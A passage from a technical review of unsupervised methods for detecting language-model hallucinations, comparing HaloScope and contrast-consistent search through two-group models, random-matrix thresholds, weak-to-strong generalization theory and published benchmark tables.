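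This is good support for using the leading directions, but not for the squared score, because spectral clustering groups points by position and so keeps the sign that squaring removes. *An ℓp theory of PCA and spectral clustering* (2020) analyzes an even simpler version that divides points by the sign of their entry in one leading vector. The standard case for these methods is two groups of equal size, which is the worst case for HaloScope's score.

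The theory also doesn't determine which side of the direction is truthful. Löffler and colleagues count errors after matching the clusters to the true groups in whichever way gives the fewest errors, so a clustering that labeled every hallucination "truthful" and every truthful answer "hallucinated" would count as perfect.

#### Centering on the truthful answers

The dependence on π comes from subtracting the average of the whole collection. If we knew the truthful mean and measured positions from there, truthful answers would be centered on 0 and hallucinated ones on ‖Δ‖ for any π, so the squared score in the example would always have an AUROC of 86%. SAL, the earlier image method of Du and colleagues, has this advantage because it takes its reference point from labeled normal data.

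Only the projection should use the new center. Suppose we estimate the truthful mean from 25 labeled answers and subtract it before the decomposition. With variance 1 in each of 4,096 dimensions, the squared distance between the estimate and the true mean is 4,096/25 ≈ 164. Subtracting the estimate shifts the whole cloud by the error vector, and the leading direction would then point along that vector. If we find the direction first and recenter only the positions along it, the error is about 0.2.

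A person with labeled true and false answers could do better by using the signed projection, which has an AUROC of 92%, instead of its square. The labels would show which sign corresponds to hallucinations.

#### Comparison with the 2024 results

On TruthfulQA, the classifier that Du and colleagues trained with true labels had an AUROC of 81%, which corresponds to means about 1.24σ apart in the two-group model. With that separation, the squared score on exactly the right direction would have an AUROC of 59% at π = 0.3 and at most 69% at any π. HaloScope's final classifier reached 78.6%.

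If the groups differed only in their means, the membership score alone would explain little of that result. The network trained on the pseudo-labels must have improved on them considerably, or the groups also differed in other ways, or the supervised classifier missed much of the information in the embeddings.

### Groups that differ only in spread

Hallucinated answers might have the same mean as truthful ones but vary more. This would happen if correct answers resembled each other and wrong ones strayed in both directions along a line. Let the standard deviation of the hallucinated answers along the leading direction be s times that of the truthful ones. The AUROC of the squared score is then

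arctan(s) / 90°

with the angle in degrees. (In radians, this is 2/π times arctan(s), where π is the circle constant 3.14 and not the hallucination rate.) For s = 2 it is 70%, and for s = 3 it is 80%.

Squaring is the right choice here, because the signed projection and even a supervised linear probe would be at chance.

The hallucination rate doesn't appear in the formula, so the orientation stays the same even when most answers are hallucinated. It depends on which group of answers varies more. If the truthful answers had twice the spread of the hallucinated ones, the AUROC would be 30%. That could happen if correct answers named many different people and places while wrong ones repeated a few stock phrases. The rule that a high score means "hallucinated" therefore needs support from data in this case too.

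### How many answers does it take?

The model so far assumes that the covariance is known. HaloScope has to estimate it from a limited number of answers, and in high dimensions chance alone produces directions with large sample variance.

Random matrix theory describes how long. Feldman, Misiakiewicz and Romanov (2024), in *Sparse PCA*, state the standard result for n points in p dimensions, where the noise has variance 1 in every direction and a single direction has extra variance ℓ. As n and p grow with p/n fixed, the leading direction of the sample carries information about the true one only if

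ℓ > √(p/n)

Below this threshold, the two are asymptotically at right angles. Above it, the squared cosine of the angle between them approaches

(1 − (p/n)/ℓ²) / (1 + (p/n)/ℓ)

The result is called the BBP transition, after Baik, Ben Arous and Péché, who discovered it for complex-valued data in *Phase transition of the largest eigenvalue for non-null complex sample covariance matrices*.

In the two-group model, the extra variance is π(1 − π)‖Δ‖²/σ². For 512 answers and 4,096 dimensions, p/n is 8, so the direction is recoverable only if

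π(1 − π)‖Δ‖²/σ² > √8 ≈ 2.83

In the example, the difference between true and false answers raises the variance by only 0.64, from 1 to 1.64, which is far too little to stand out. In a sample this small, pure noise of variance 1 produces a leading direction with a sample variance of about (1 + √8)² ≈ 14.7.

The next table applies the formula to the example at π = 0.2, with no competing feature. The formula assumes the data follow a single bell curve, so using it for two groups is an approximation.

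| Unlabeled answers | Squared cosine with Δ | AUROC of the squared score on new answers |
|---|---|---|
| 512 (TruthfulQA) | about 0 | about 50% |
| 7,370 (TriviaQA) | about 0 | about 50% |
| 20,000 | 0.38 | 62% |
| 100,000 | 0.85 | 73% |
| Unlimited | 1 | 75% |

The direction begins to emerge at 10,000 answers. Under these assumptions, with only 512 answers and π = 0.2, it can be found only if the means are more than 4.2σ apart. The two groups would then hardly overlap, and a supervised probe that found the right direction would have an AUROC of about 99.9%.

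#### Why real embeddings behave differently

These assumptions conflict with the 2024 experiments. HaloScope reached 73% on TruthfulQA with only 100 unlabeled answers, a sample size at which the threshold would be √(4,096/100) = 6.4. To meet that threshold at π = 0.3, the means would have to be 5.5σ apart. A probe would then make almost no mistakes, yet the supervised classifier reached only 81%. Either the embeddings vary in far fewer than 4,096 directions, or HaloScope's result depended heavily on something other than the leading direction, such as the labels used to choose its settings.

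Noise concentrated in a few directions lowers the threshold. If the within-group variation were spread evenly over 50 directions and negligible in the rest, p would effectively be 50, and the threshold for 512 answers would be √(50/512) ≈ 0.31, well below the example's 0.64. The squared cosine would be 0.66, and the squared score would have an AUROC of 69% on new answers. *Fluctuations of sample eigenvalues in a spiked covariance model with Haar-rotated spikes* (2026) notes that the threshold disappears as p/n approaches zero.

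Real variation is also uneven within those directions, so no single number replaces √(p/n). *Spectral Phase Transition and Optimal PCA in Block-Structured Spiked models* (2024) studies noise whose strength differs between blocks of the data and finds a threshold that depends on the noise levels across all the blocks. *Finite sample approximation results for principal component analysis* (2009) gives a rough rule that places the transition where the signal's variance is about as large as the largest variance the noise produces in any direction.

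Uneven variation therefore reduces the number of answers needed to find the leading direction reliably, but it also makes it more likely that a direction with a large variance of its own will displace Δ. Collecting more unlabeled answers only makes the estimate of the leading direction more reliable. If topic varies more than truth, the result will be a more precise estimate of the topic direction.

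The singular values can partly show whether the leading direction reflects a real feature or noise. The textbook *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) explains that a direction produces a singular value outside the continuous range filled by noise only if it is strong enough. If no value stands apart from that range, a user has little reason to trust the leading direction. A separate value indicates that some real feature is present, but that feature may not be truth.

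### What extra directions gain and cost

In the example with a topic feature of variance 2, the first direction tracks topic and the second tracks truth. Numerical integration gives these AUROCs for the score over k directions without singular-value weights, assuming a known covariance:

- With k = 1, it is 50%, because the score uses only topic.
- With k = 2, it rises to 69%, compared with 75% for the truth direction alone.
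- With k = 10, it falls to 62%, because the eight further directions add only noise.

This matches Du and colleagues' finding that a moderate k worked best on TruthfulQA, though other arrangements of the data could produce the same pattern. Weighting by singular values lowers the k = 2 figure slightly, to 68%, because it gives the topic direction more weight.

Löffler and colleagues also recommend weighting by singular values, but their advice doesn't justify HaloScope's weights. They multiply each left singular vector by its singular value, which gives the ordinary projections fᵢ · vⱼ. HaloScope squares those projections and then multiplies by the singular value again.

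Extra directions help much more if hallucinated answers spread more widely than true ones in many directions. If they spread twice as widely in each of k directions, the AUROC rises from 70% at k = 1 to 80% at k = 2, 90% at k = 4 and 98% at k = 10. Each direction adds independent evidence, and their order doesn't matter.

If only one direction matters, though, it may rank arbitrarily low by variance. *Clustering Mixtures of Bounded Covariance Distributions Under Optimal Separation* (2023) constructs a mixture in which two groups differ along a direction with very little variance. Even with unlimited data, the number of principal components needed to capture that direction can grow in proportion to the dimension. In 4,096-dimensional embeddings, the ten directions that Du and colleagues tried could easily miss such a direction.

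### How a classifier can beat its own training labels

The two-group model also offers an explanation for why HaloScope's final classifier outperformed the membership score that produced its training labels.

Return to the example with π = 0.2 and the right direction, and suppose HaloScope flags every answer more than 1.5 from the average. The truthful mean is at −0.4 and the hallucinated mean at 1.6, so 512 answers would divide roughly as follows:

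| Position along Δ | Pseudo-label | Hallucinated answers | Truthful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 1.5 | Hallucinated | 55 | 12 |
| Between −1.5 and 1.5 | Truthful | 47 | 342 |
| Below −1.5 | Hallucinated | 0 | 56 |

More than half of the 123 flagged answers are truthful, and most of these mistakes are at the lower end. A linear classifier can flag only one end, and the upper end has slightly more flagged answers, 67 against 56. The average position is 0.32 for flagged answers and −0.10 for the others, so the best linear fit slopes upwards.

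AUROC depends only on the order of the answers, so even a shallow upward slope ranks them by their signed position. That ranking has an AUROC of 92%, compared with 75% for the squared score that produced the labels. In practice the classifier will also pick up noise from the other dimensions, so 92% is an upper limit.

At π = 0.5, both ends have equally many flagged answers, so the classifier has nothing to learn. At π = 0.8, the slope reverses, and the AUROC drops from 25% for the squared score to 8% for the classifier. Training on the pseudo-labels exaggerates their orientation, whether or not it is correct.

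#### Why a flexible classifier would copy the mistakes

With enough data and training, a classifier flexible enough to flag both ends would reproduce the membership score, including its errors. Standard theory about noisy labels doesn't rule this out. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan, 2016) shows that a flexible classifier can learn the correct ranking from wrongly labeled examples for a broad class of random errors. But the result requires, among other conditions, that for every embedding, the chance of mislabeling a hallucinated answer plus the chance of mislabeling a truthful one is less than 1.

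In the example, HaloScope mislabels 46% of the hallucinated answers and about 17% of the truthful ones. If these errors were random, the two rates would add up to well under 1 at every position, and a large enough collection would give the correct ranking. But HaloScope gives all answers at the same position the same label, so at each position it mislabels either every hallucinated answer and no truthful ones, or the reverse. The two rates therefore add up to exactly 1 at every position, and the guarantee of a correct ranking never applies.

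Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, develop a theory for deterministic labels like these. They find that a student model can correct its teacher's mistakes if it can't fit those mistakes without making additional errors. A linear classifier meets this condition in the example, because flagging the 56 truthful answers at the lower end would make it miss the 67 flagged answers at the upper end.

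They also describe a student model that only copies its teacher. Suppose the teacher is a simple rule that labels reviews positive if they contain "incredible" and negative if they contain "horrible". A classifier that sees only which words occur can fit these labels perfectly by looking for the same two words and learn nothing new. A linear classifier on top of a pretrained sentence representation did better than the rule.

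#### Is HaloScope's network close to linear?

HaloScope's network is nonlinear, so it could flag both ends of the direction, but on TruthfulQA its training may well stop before it learns to do so. *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity* (2019) reports that networks trained by gradient descent first learn an essentially linear classifier and become more complex later, and HaloScope's network receives only about 50 updates on TruthfulQA.

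*From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) analyzes a related case in which a two-layer network learns from a linear model's labels. With plenty of data, the network corrects wrong labels early in training but can get worse if training continues. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists early stopping as one existing explanation for why a student model can outperform its teacher.

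Short training matters even for an exactly linear classifier. With 512 answers in 4,096 dimensions, a linear function can generally fit any set of labels perfectly by using incidental differences between individual answers. It has to rely on the pattern that many answers share only if the collection is larger or training stops early.

No published experiment checks whether HaloScope's classifier gains its accuracy this way, and one result suggests that it isn't the only way. Du and colleagues also trained classifiers on pseudo-labels from semantic entropy, SelfCheckGPT and a version of contrast-consistent search. These classifiers had AUROCs 1 to 4 points higher than the scores themselves on TruthfulQA and TyDiQA-GP. None of those scores squares a projection, so part of the gain probably comes from averaging over ordinary errors or from tuning on the validation labels.

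The explanation also fails if the groups differ only in spread. Flagged answers are then equally common at both ends of the leading direction, so a linear classifier cannot separate them from the other answers, and only a more flexible classifier can match the score.

#### What the classifier follows

A nearly linear classifier could also reduce the errors that other features cause. In the example with topic and truth, the two-direction score has an AUROC of 69%. If topic varies symmetrically, flagged answers are equally common at both ends of the topic axis, and the classifier gives that axis no weight. Flagged answers are more common at the hallucinated end of Δ, so the classifier tends towards the signed projection on Δ, which has the same AUROC ceiling of 92%. This requires k to be large enough to include Δ, because with k = 1 the labels depend only on topic.

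The correction works because topic is symmetric in this example, while the hallucinated answers form a small group far out on one side. The classifier would learn a different lopsided feature just as readily. Suppose 5% of the answers are refusals, such as "I have no comment", and their embeddings lie far from the rest. HaloScope would flag them, and the classifier would learn to recognize refusals whether or not the labeling rule counts them as hallucinations. *Trust Functions* (2026) summarizes recent theory on students and weaker teachers similarly: students inherit a teacher's systematic mistakes unless the geometry of the data allows them to correct these.

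## How does contrast-consistent search find a truth direction without labels?

Contrast-consistent search (CCS) looks for a truth direction by comparing two opposite answers to the same question, one of which must be true. HaloScope's leading direction can follow topic, length or anything else that varies more than truth does. In CCS, both answers have the same topic, so comparing them cancels out its effect. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced CCS, the older of the two methods, for questions with two possible answers. On free-form answers, CCS scored well below HaloScope in 2024, but tests in 2026 gave mixed results.

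### From a question to a normalized pair

Contrast-consistent search (CCS) builds a contrast pair from each question without using the correct answer. For "Are cats mammals?", the pair is the question followed by "Yes" and the same question followed by "No". For a movie review, the two candidate answers can be "positive" and "negative". The language model processes both texts without generating any, and CCS saves the hidden state of each text's last token, by default from the last layer.

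The two embeddings differ mainly in whether the text ends in "Yes" or "No" and in whether it is true or false. CCS is meant to find the difference in truth, so it first removes the difference in endings by subtracting the average "Yes" embedding from every "Yes" embedding and the average "No" embedding from every "No" embedding. Burns and colleagues also rescale the embeddings but consider that step less important.

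In a toy example, each embedding has three numbers, which reflect the topic, the final word and truth.

| Text | Embedding | After normalization |
|---|---|---|
| Are cats mammals? Yes (true) | (5, 2, 1) | (5, 0, 1) |
| Are cats mammals? No (false) | (5, −2, −1) | (5, 0, −1) |
| Is 22+59=237? Yes (false) | (−5, 2, −1) | (−5, 0, −1) |
| Is 22+59=237? No (true) | (−5, −2, 1) | (−5, 0, 1) |

The average "Yes" embedding is (0, 2, 0) and the average "No" embedding is (0, −2, 0), so normalization sets the middle number to zero. The embeddings still vary far more with topic than with truth.

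### A loss with two terms

CCS then trains a linear probe, which multiplies an embedding by a vector of weights θ, adds a constant b, and uses the sigmoid curve to turn the result into a probability that the text is true. Call this probability p⁺ for the "Yes" text and p⁻ for the "No" text. Training minimizes the average over all pairs of

(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term, the consistency loss, is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second term, the confidence loss, is zero when the probe gives at least one of the texts a probability of 0.

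| p⁺ | p⁻ | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

A useless probe can minimize either term alone. A probe that always outputs 0.5 has no consistency loss, and one that always outputs 0 has no confidence loss. Together, the terms favor probes that confidently give the two texts opposite values. A probe that relied on topic would have a high loss because it would give both cat texts a similar probability, as in the third row.

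Without normalization, a probe could reach a loss of zero while ignoring the questions, by outputting 1 for every text ending in "Yes" and 0 for every text ending in "No". Normalization gives both groups of embeddings the same average, so no linear probe can put all the "Yes" texts on one side and all the "No" texts on the other.

Burns and colleagues train the probe from ten random starting points and keep the run with the lowest loss, which also requires no labels. For a new question, they average p⁺ and 1 − p⁻ and answer "Yes" if the average is above 0.5.

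### Which side is true?

The last two rows of the table have the same loss, although they give opposite answers. Reversing the signs of θ and b replaces every probability p with 1 − p. This doesn't change the consistency loss, and it doesn't change the confidence loss either if the probe is perfectly consistent. CCS therefore has the same orientation problem as HaloScope.

Burns and colleagues avoided the problem in their experiments by computing test accuracy both ways and keeping the higher figure. That uses test labels, but it gives only a small advantage. On 400 test questions, a probe guessing at random would average about 52% instead of 50%.

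They also describe a way to find the orientation without labels. If the probe puts statements A and B on opposite sides, one should be true and the other false. "A and B" should then be false and "A or B" true, so the side where the probe puts "A and B" is the false side. This works only if the language model can evaluate combined statements. *Surely You're Lying, Mr. Model* (Bashkansky, Loughridge and Tang) used this kind of logic to make CCS fully unsupervised.

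### The original experiment

Burns and colleagues tested six models on ten datasets, covering sentiment, topics, story endings, common sense and several kinds of question answering. They took up to 1,000 examples from each dataset, with equal numbers of each correct label, and used 60% for training and 40% for testing.

They compared CCS with zero-shot prediction, which picks the answer the model considers more probable. The calibrated version of zero-shot prediction shifts the cut-off so that the model gives each answer half the time. They also trained logistic regression with true labels to estimate the best possible result. The table leaves out the sixth model, T0, because its developers trained it on nine of the ten datasets.

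| Model | Calibrated zero-shot accuracy (%) | CCS (%) | Leading direction of the differences (%) | Logistic regression with labels (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 64.3 | 62.1 | 65.7 | 79.8 |
| DeBERTa | 76.3 | 78.5 | 77.0 | 86.1 |
| GPT-J | 56.0 | 61.7 | 60.8 | 78.1 |
| T5 | 58.8 | 71.5 | 68.3 | 84.6 |
| UnifiedQA | 80.4 | 82.1 | 78.8 | 89.8 |
| Average | 67.2 | 71.2 | 70.1 | 83.7 |

CCS was 4 points more accurate on average than calibrated zero-shot prediction and less sensitive to the wording of the prompt, with a standard deviation across prompts of 3.2 points compared with 6.1. But CCS was 12.5 points less accurate than logistic regression with labels. This gap was largest for RoBERTa, at 17.7 points, and nearly as large for GPT-J. GPT-J is the only one of the five models with the same left-to-right design as the models in HaloScope's tests, and Bashkansky and colleagues also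 describe CCS as performing poorly on such models.

The probes worked across datasets. A probe trained on Amazon reviews averaged 71.8% accuracy over the datasets, slightly more than probes trained on each dataset separately. This is evidence that the probes had not merely learned quirks of their own datasets. But the method still used unlabeled data from the new dataset, as in HaloScope's transfer test, because Burns and colleagues normalized each dataset separately.

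"Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" also tries to mislead models by starting the prompt with absurd answers, for example that telescopes work by emitting eye beams. UnifiedQA's zero-shot accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS's accuracy rose slightly, from 82.1% to 83.8%. A prefix with correct answers had a similar effect, so the unusual text may have caused UnifiedQA's drop. The drop is therefore weak evidence that UnifiedQA represented the right answers internally but copied the false ones. CCS was robust only when it used hidden states from UnifiedQA's encoder, which reads the input. With states from the decoder, which writes the output, the misleading prefix lowered CCS's accuracy from 81.0% to 73.5%.

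### Do the pairs or the loss do the work?

Burns and colleagues also tested a simpler method without the CCS loss. It subtracts the normalized "No" embedding from the normalized "Yes" embedding of each pair, finds the leading direction of these differences, and classifies each question by the sign of its projection. In the toy example, the differences are (0, 0, 2) for the cat question and (0, 0, −2) for the sum. These differences have no topic component, so their leading direction is the truth axis.

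This version averaged 70.1%, 1.1 points less than CCS. A third version, which scored 70.2%, looks for a direction along which the differences form two tight groups, by minimizing the variance on each side of zero relative to the total variance. Its result, unlike the leading direction, doesn't depend on how the model scales its features.

*Contrast Pairs Drive the Empirical Performance of Contrast Consistent Search* (Emmons, 2023) concludes from these results that the contrast pairs account for almost all of the method's performance. Other researchers had usually explained CCS by its consistency loss and hardly mentioned the pairs. The averages support Emmons's conclusion, since CCS scored 21.2 points above guessing and the leading direction of the differences scored 20.1 points above it.

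Burns and colleagues found that CCS sometimes does well after training on a single contrast pair, though the results varied a lot between datasets. Almost any direction that separates one pair can reach a low loss if the weights are large enough. Since the loss then does little to single out the truth direction, the difference between the two embeddings must already point roughly along it.

However, the loss made a difference on T0, where CCS reached 77.6% and the leading direction only 65.3%. As noted in the discussion of Emmons's post, principal component analysis on differences also has a similar structure to the CCS loss, because both favor directions that push the two texts of a pair far apart. The comparison therefore shows that CCS's particular formula adds little on average, but it doesn't show that contrasting the two answers is unimportant.

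Fry, Fallows and colleagues found in *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search* (2023) that a different loss could produce a probe with almost the same weights as CCS. With a better setting, their loss appeared to reach a higher accuracy, so the original formula does not seem to be special.

### What subtraction removes

The two-group model from the previous section shows how much pairing can help. Suppose the embeddings of the two texts are

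"Yes": aᵢ + y + tᵢΔ/2 + noise

"No": aᵢ + n − tᵢΔ/2 + noise

Here aᵢ is everything that question i contributes to both texts, including its topic, and y and n are the effects of the final words. As before, Δ runs from the truthful mean to the hallucinated mean. The sign tᵢ is 1 if "Yes" is the false answer and −1 if "No" is. Subtracting the second embedding from the first leaves

(y − n) + tᵢΔ + noise

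The question's contribution has gone, and y − n is the same for every pair, so normalization removes it. If "Yes" is the true answer to a share q of the questions, the variance of the differences along Δ is

4q(1 − q)‖Δ‖² + 2σ²

The noise variance doubles because both texts contribute noise. In a collection of single answers, truth adds only π(1 − π)‖Δ‖².

In the earlier example (means 2 apart, σ = 1), topic's variance of 2 exceeded the variance of 1.64 along Δ, so the leading direction aligned with topic. With balanced pairs, the variance is 4 + 2 = 6 along Δ and 2 in every other direction, provided that topic affects both texts in a pair equally. The leading direction now aligns with truth, and once it is oriented, projecting onto it identifies the true answer in 92% of pairs.

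Any feature that takes opposite values in the two paired texts remains after the subtraction, so CCS can find a feature other than truth.

#### The need for balanced pairs

The factor 4q(1 − q) is 1 when half the true answers are "Yes", 0.36 when 90% are, and 0 when all of them are. In the last case, an answer is true exactly when it ends in "Yes", so normalization removes the difference between true and false along with the difference between "Yes" and "No".

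All the original experiments used balanced datasets, and balancing a dataset requires labels. Angsten and Hays (2023) point this out in *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* and show that imbalance can harm CCS and similar methods. If the two answers don't have fixed names like "Yes" and "No", an experimenter can correct the imbalance without labels by randomly choosing which answer to subtract from the other.

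#### The same idea in representation engineering

In *Representation Engineering* (2023), Zou, Phan and colleagues applied principal components of differences to a wider range of concepts. They collected hidden states for pairs of texts that differ mainly in one respect, such as whether the text tells the model to be honest or dishonest. They subtracted the hidden states within each pair and took the first principal component of the differences as the direction for that concept. To score a new hidden state, they projected it onto this direction. An experimenter who wrote the instructions also knows which end of the direction corresponds to honesty, which is a mild form of supervision.

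Du and colleagues argue that HaloScope improves on this approach by using several directions instead of one and by training a classifier instead of scoring answers by projection alone. Both choices helped HaloScope in their experiments, which didn't include representation engineering. But HaloScope's directions come from unpaired answers, so the first direction may well follow topic. A direction from paired differences needs these corrections less.

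### Free-form answers are hard to oppose

HaloScope can use any answer the model has written, while CCS also needs a second text that must have the opposite truth value. But HaloScope keeps all the variation that pairing would remove.

Free-form answers rarely come in such pairs. One TriviaQA question asks who became British Prime Minister after Arthur Balfour. "Herbert Asquith" and "David Lloyd George" are both wrong, because the next Prime Minister was Henry Campbell-Bannerman. The consistency loss would still push the probe to classify one of them as true.

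One solution is to show the model its own answer, ask whether it is correct, and append "Yes" in one text and "No" in the other. This always gives a proper contrast pair but requires running the model on two more texts. The result again depends on the hallucination rate π, because "Yes" is the true reply whenever the answer is truthful. The share q is therefore 1 − π, and truth adds 4π(1 − π)‖Δ‖² to the variance of the differences. This is four times as much as in HaloScope's collection, while the noise only doubles, but it still shrinks towards zero when hallucinations are rare.

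The studies that compare CCS with HaloScope don't say whether they built pairs this way.

### The comparison in 2024

Du and colleagues tested two versions of CCS, one trained on human-written answers and the other on the same model-generated answers as HaloScope. They don't explain how they found an opposite for each answer in either version.

| Model | Dataset | CCS, human-written answers: AUROC (%) | CCS, model's answers (%) | HaloScope (%) |
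|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7b-chat | TruthfulQA | 61.27 | 67.95 | 78.64 |
| LLaMA-2-7b-chat | TriviaQA | 60.73 | 63.61 | 77.40 |
| LLaMA-2-7b-chat | CoQA | 50.22 | 51.32 | 76.42 |
| LLaMA-2-7b-chat | TyDiQA-GP | 75.49 | 80.38 | 94.04 |
| OPT-6.7b | TruthfulQA | 60.27 | 63.91 | 73.17 |
| OPT-6.7b | TriviaQA | 51.11 | 53.89 | 72.36 |
| OPT-6.7b | CoQA | 53.09 | 57.95 | 77.64 |
| OPT-6.7b | TyDiQA-GP | 65.73 | 64.62 | 80.98 |

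HaloScope beat CCS by 9 to 25 points when CCS was trained on the model's own answers. Training on these answers helped CCS in seven of the eight cases, and Du and colleagues suggest that they better represent the text a detector has to judge. The benefit was often small, and on TruthfulQA with LLaMA-2-7b-chat it fell from 6.7 points in the main test to 1.5 on a second split of the data.

Du and colleagues attribute HaloScope's lead to its membership score, but the choice of layer may also have contributed. They tuned HaloScope's layer on validation labels but ran CCS with its default settings, which use the last layer. Burns and colleagues had found that middle layers worked better than the last ones for T5 and UnifiedQA.

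HaloScope's lead was much smaller on two other tasks. It led by 2.6 points at finding false sentences in generated articles and by 4.5 points at finding hallucinations in summaries. The tests had roughly 480 and 250 examples, so either lead could be due to chance. CCS was also about level with HaloScope on two of the four datasets when Park and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B in 2025.

### The comparisons in 2026

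*Harnessing Reasoning Trajectories for Hallucination Detection via Answer-agreement Representation Shaping* compares the two methods on reasoning models.

| Model | Dataset | CCS AUROC (%) | HaloScope (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | TruthfulQA | 66.85 | 57.78 |
| Qwen3-8B | TriviaQA | 59.24 | 55.73 |
| Qwen3-8B | GSM8K | 57.98 | 66.24 |
| Qwen3-8B | MATH-500 | 55.64 | 59.81 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | TruthfulQA | 59.62 | 58.10 |
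| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | TriviaQA | 63.99 | 56.61 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | GSM8K | 53.30 | 55.16 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | MATH-500 | 54.44 | 63.77 |

On both models, CCS did better on the two question-answering datasets and HaloScope on the two sets of math problems.

On a second split of the data for Qwen3-8B, CCS scored 59.8% on TruthfulQA and HaloScope only 34.2%. A useless detector is unlikely to score 16 points below 50% by chance on about 200 test answers, so HaloScope's score was probably informative but reversed. Flipping it would have given 65.8%, higher than CCS. The validation labels should have prevented this reversal, and Zhang and colleagues don't explain the result.

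The paper's "CCS" also differs from the original. It trains a linear classifier on balanced "positive" and "negative" pairs of embeddings, represented by difference vectors. It uses binary cross-entropy, a standard loss for learning from labeled examples, instead of the consistency and confidence losses. The paper doesn't say what makes an example positive or negative. If "positive" means truthful, this is a supervised method.

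The test may also have been easier for CCS, because Zhang and colleagues computed its AUROC on differences between embeddings. A difference contains more information than a single answer if it compares a truthful answer with a hallucinated one. In the two-group example, the AUROC would be about 98% for differences and 92% for single answers.

Another of their results adds to this doubt. After they passed the embeddings through a linear map trained without truth labels, their version of CCS beat HaloScope by 12 to 25 points in all eight cases and beat the supervised probe in six. A label-free method can beat a badly trained probe, but beating it this often could also mean that CCS received labels through its pairs or had an easier test.

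Zhang and colleagues raised the AUROC of CCS by 4 to 9 points on all four datasets by reducing the Qwen3-8B embeddings with principal component analysis before training. The directions with the most variance therefore kept information that their version of CCS could use, even though HaloScope did poorly on TruthfulQA and TriviaQA.

OpenHalDet uses the original contrast-consistent search (CCS) loss, then uses training labels to choose which end of the direction means true. Li and colleagues store a positive and a negative embedding for each example but don't describe how they made the two texts they embedded.

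| Model | Question answering: CCS (%) | Question answering: HaloScope (%) | Math: CCS (%) | Math: HaloScope (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.51 | 60.57 | 68.97 | 63.95 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 53.82 | 60.89 | 64.58 | 64.35 |
| Qwen3-8B | 58.24 | 59.23 | 73.39 | 68.68 |
| Qwen3-14B | 61.70 | 56.64 | 71.78 | 69.86 |

HaloScope averaged higher on question answering for three of the four models, and CCS averaged higher on math for all four. CCS also led by 5 to 16 points on all four models on TheoremQA, a set of science and math problems. HaloScope was better on all four at detecting wrong calls to software tools, where CCS was close to chance. The HaloScope scores for the two Llama models probably contain a copying error, so those rows are less reliable.

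The near tie between CCS and HaloScope in question answering on Qwen3-8B depends on one very small test set. On HotpotQA, CCS scored 82.8% and HaloScope 59.4%. The AUROCs Li and colleagues report for HotpotQA are consistent with a test set that has only 64 possible pairs of a hallucinated and a truthful answer, for example eight answers of each kind. Without HotpotQA, CCS would average 54.7% and HaloScope 59.2%.

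The pattern in OpenHalDet is nearly the opposite of what Zhang and colleagues found. Even with the same model and dataset, Qwen3-8B on GSM8K, OpenHalDet reports 69.9% for CCS and 56.9% for HaloScope, while Zhang and colleagues report 58.0% for CCS and 66.2% for HaloScope. The studies used different losses for CCS, different embeddings and different versions of HaloScope, and may also have built their pairs differently. The results therefore don't show that either method is better suited to math or to factual questions.

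## What have unsupervised directions turned out to represent?

Contrast-consistent search (CCS) and the leading direction tend to find whichever feature varies most in their data. In one experiment, both sorted movie reviews by a random word at the end of the prompt instead of by whether the review was positive. On short factual statements that all follow one template, the leading direction often separates true from false. This is less likely with a model's free-form answers, which also vary in topic, length and format.

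### Any yes-or-no feature can satisfy the CCS loss

CCS trains a probe to give the two texts of a contrast pair confident and opposite probabilities. Burns and colleagues argued that few features other than truth were likely to meet this requirement. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) prove in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that every yes-or-no feature of the questions meets it perfectly.

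Take a feature h that is 1 for questions about animals and 0 for all others. Suppose a probe outputs p⁺ = h for the "Yes" text and p⁻ = 1 − h for the "No" text. The two parts of the loss are then

(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² = (h − h)² = 0

min(p⁺, p⁻)² = min(h, 1 − h)² = 0

The second part is zero because h is always 0 or 1. This probe reaches the lowest possible loss by labeling all questions about animals "Yes" and all other questions "No".

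A second theorem covers probes that are less than fully confident. For any probe and any set of questions, replacing p⁺ and p⁻ with 1 − p⁺ and 1 − p⁻ on those questions only flips the probe's answers to them but leaves its loss unchanged. This holds for a slightly corrected loss, which treats outputs near 1 like outputs near 0. The orientation problem is the special case in which every answer flips.

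The theorems show only that such probes exist. CCS uses a linear probe, so it can learn to recognize questions about animals only if some direction in the embeddings gives the required outputs. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this limit, and their experiments test what CCS learns in practice.

### Random words and other people's opinions

They used three of the original CCS datasets: IMDb (movie reviews), BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage) and DBpedia (topics of short texts). The models were T5-11B, a version of it trained to follow instructions (T5-FLAN-XXL), and Chinchilla-70B. They trained each method from 50 random starting points and compared CCS with two simpler methods: the leading direction of the paired differences, and k-means, which sorts the differences into two clusters.

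In the first experiment, they added "Banana" to the end of a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the other half. For Chinchilla on IMDb, the label-free methods identified the reviews' sentiment well with ordinary prompts, but their accuracy fell to chance level (50%) with the extra words. The leading direction and k-means separated "Banana" from "Shed" instead, and many of the CCS probes did so with 100% accuracy.

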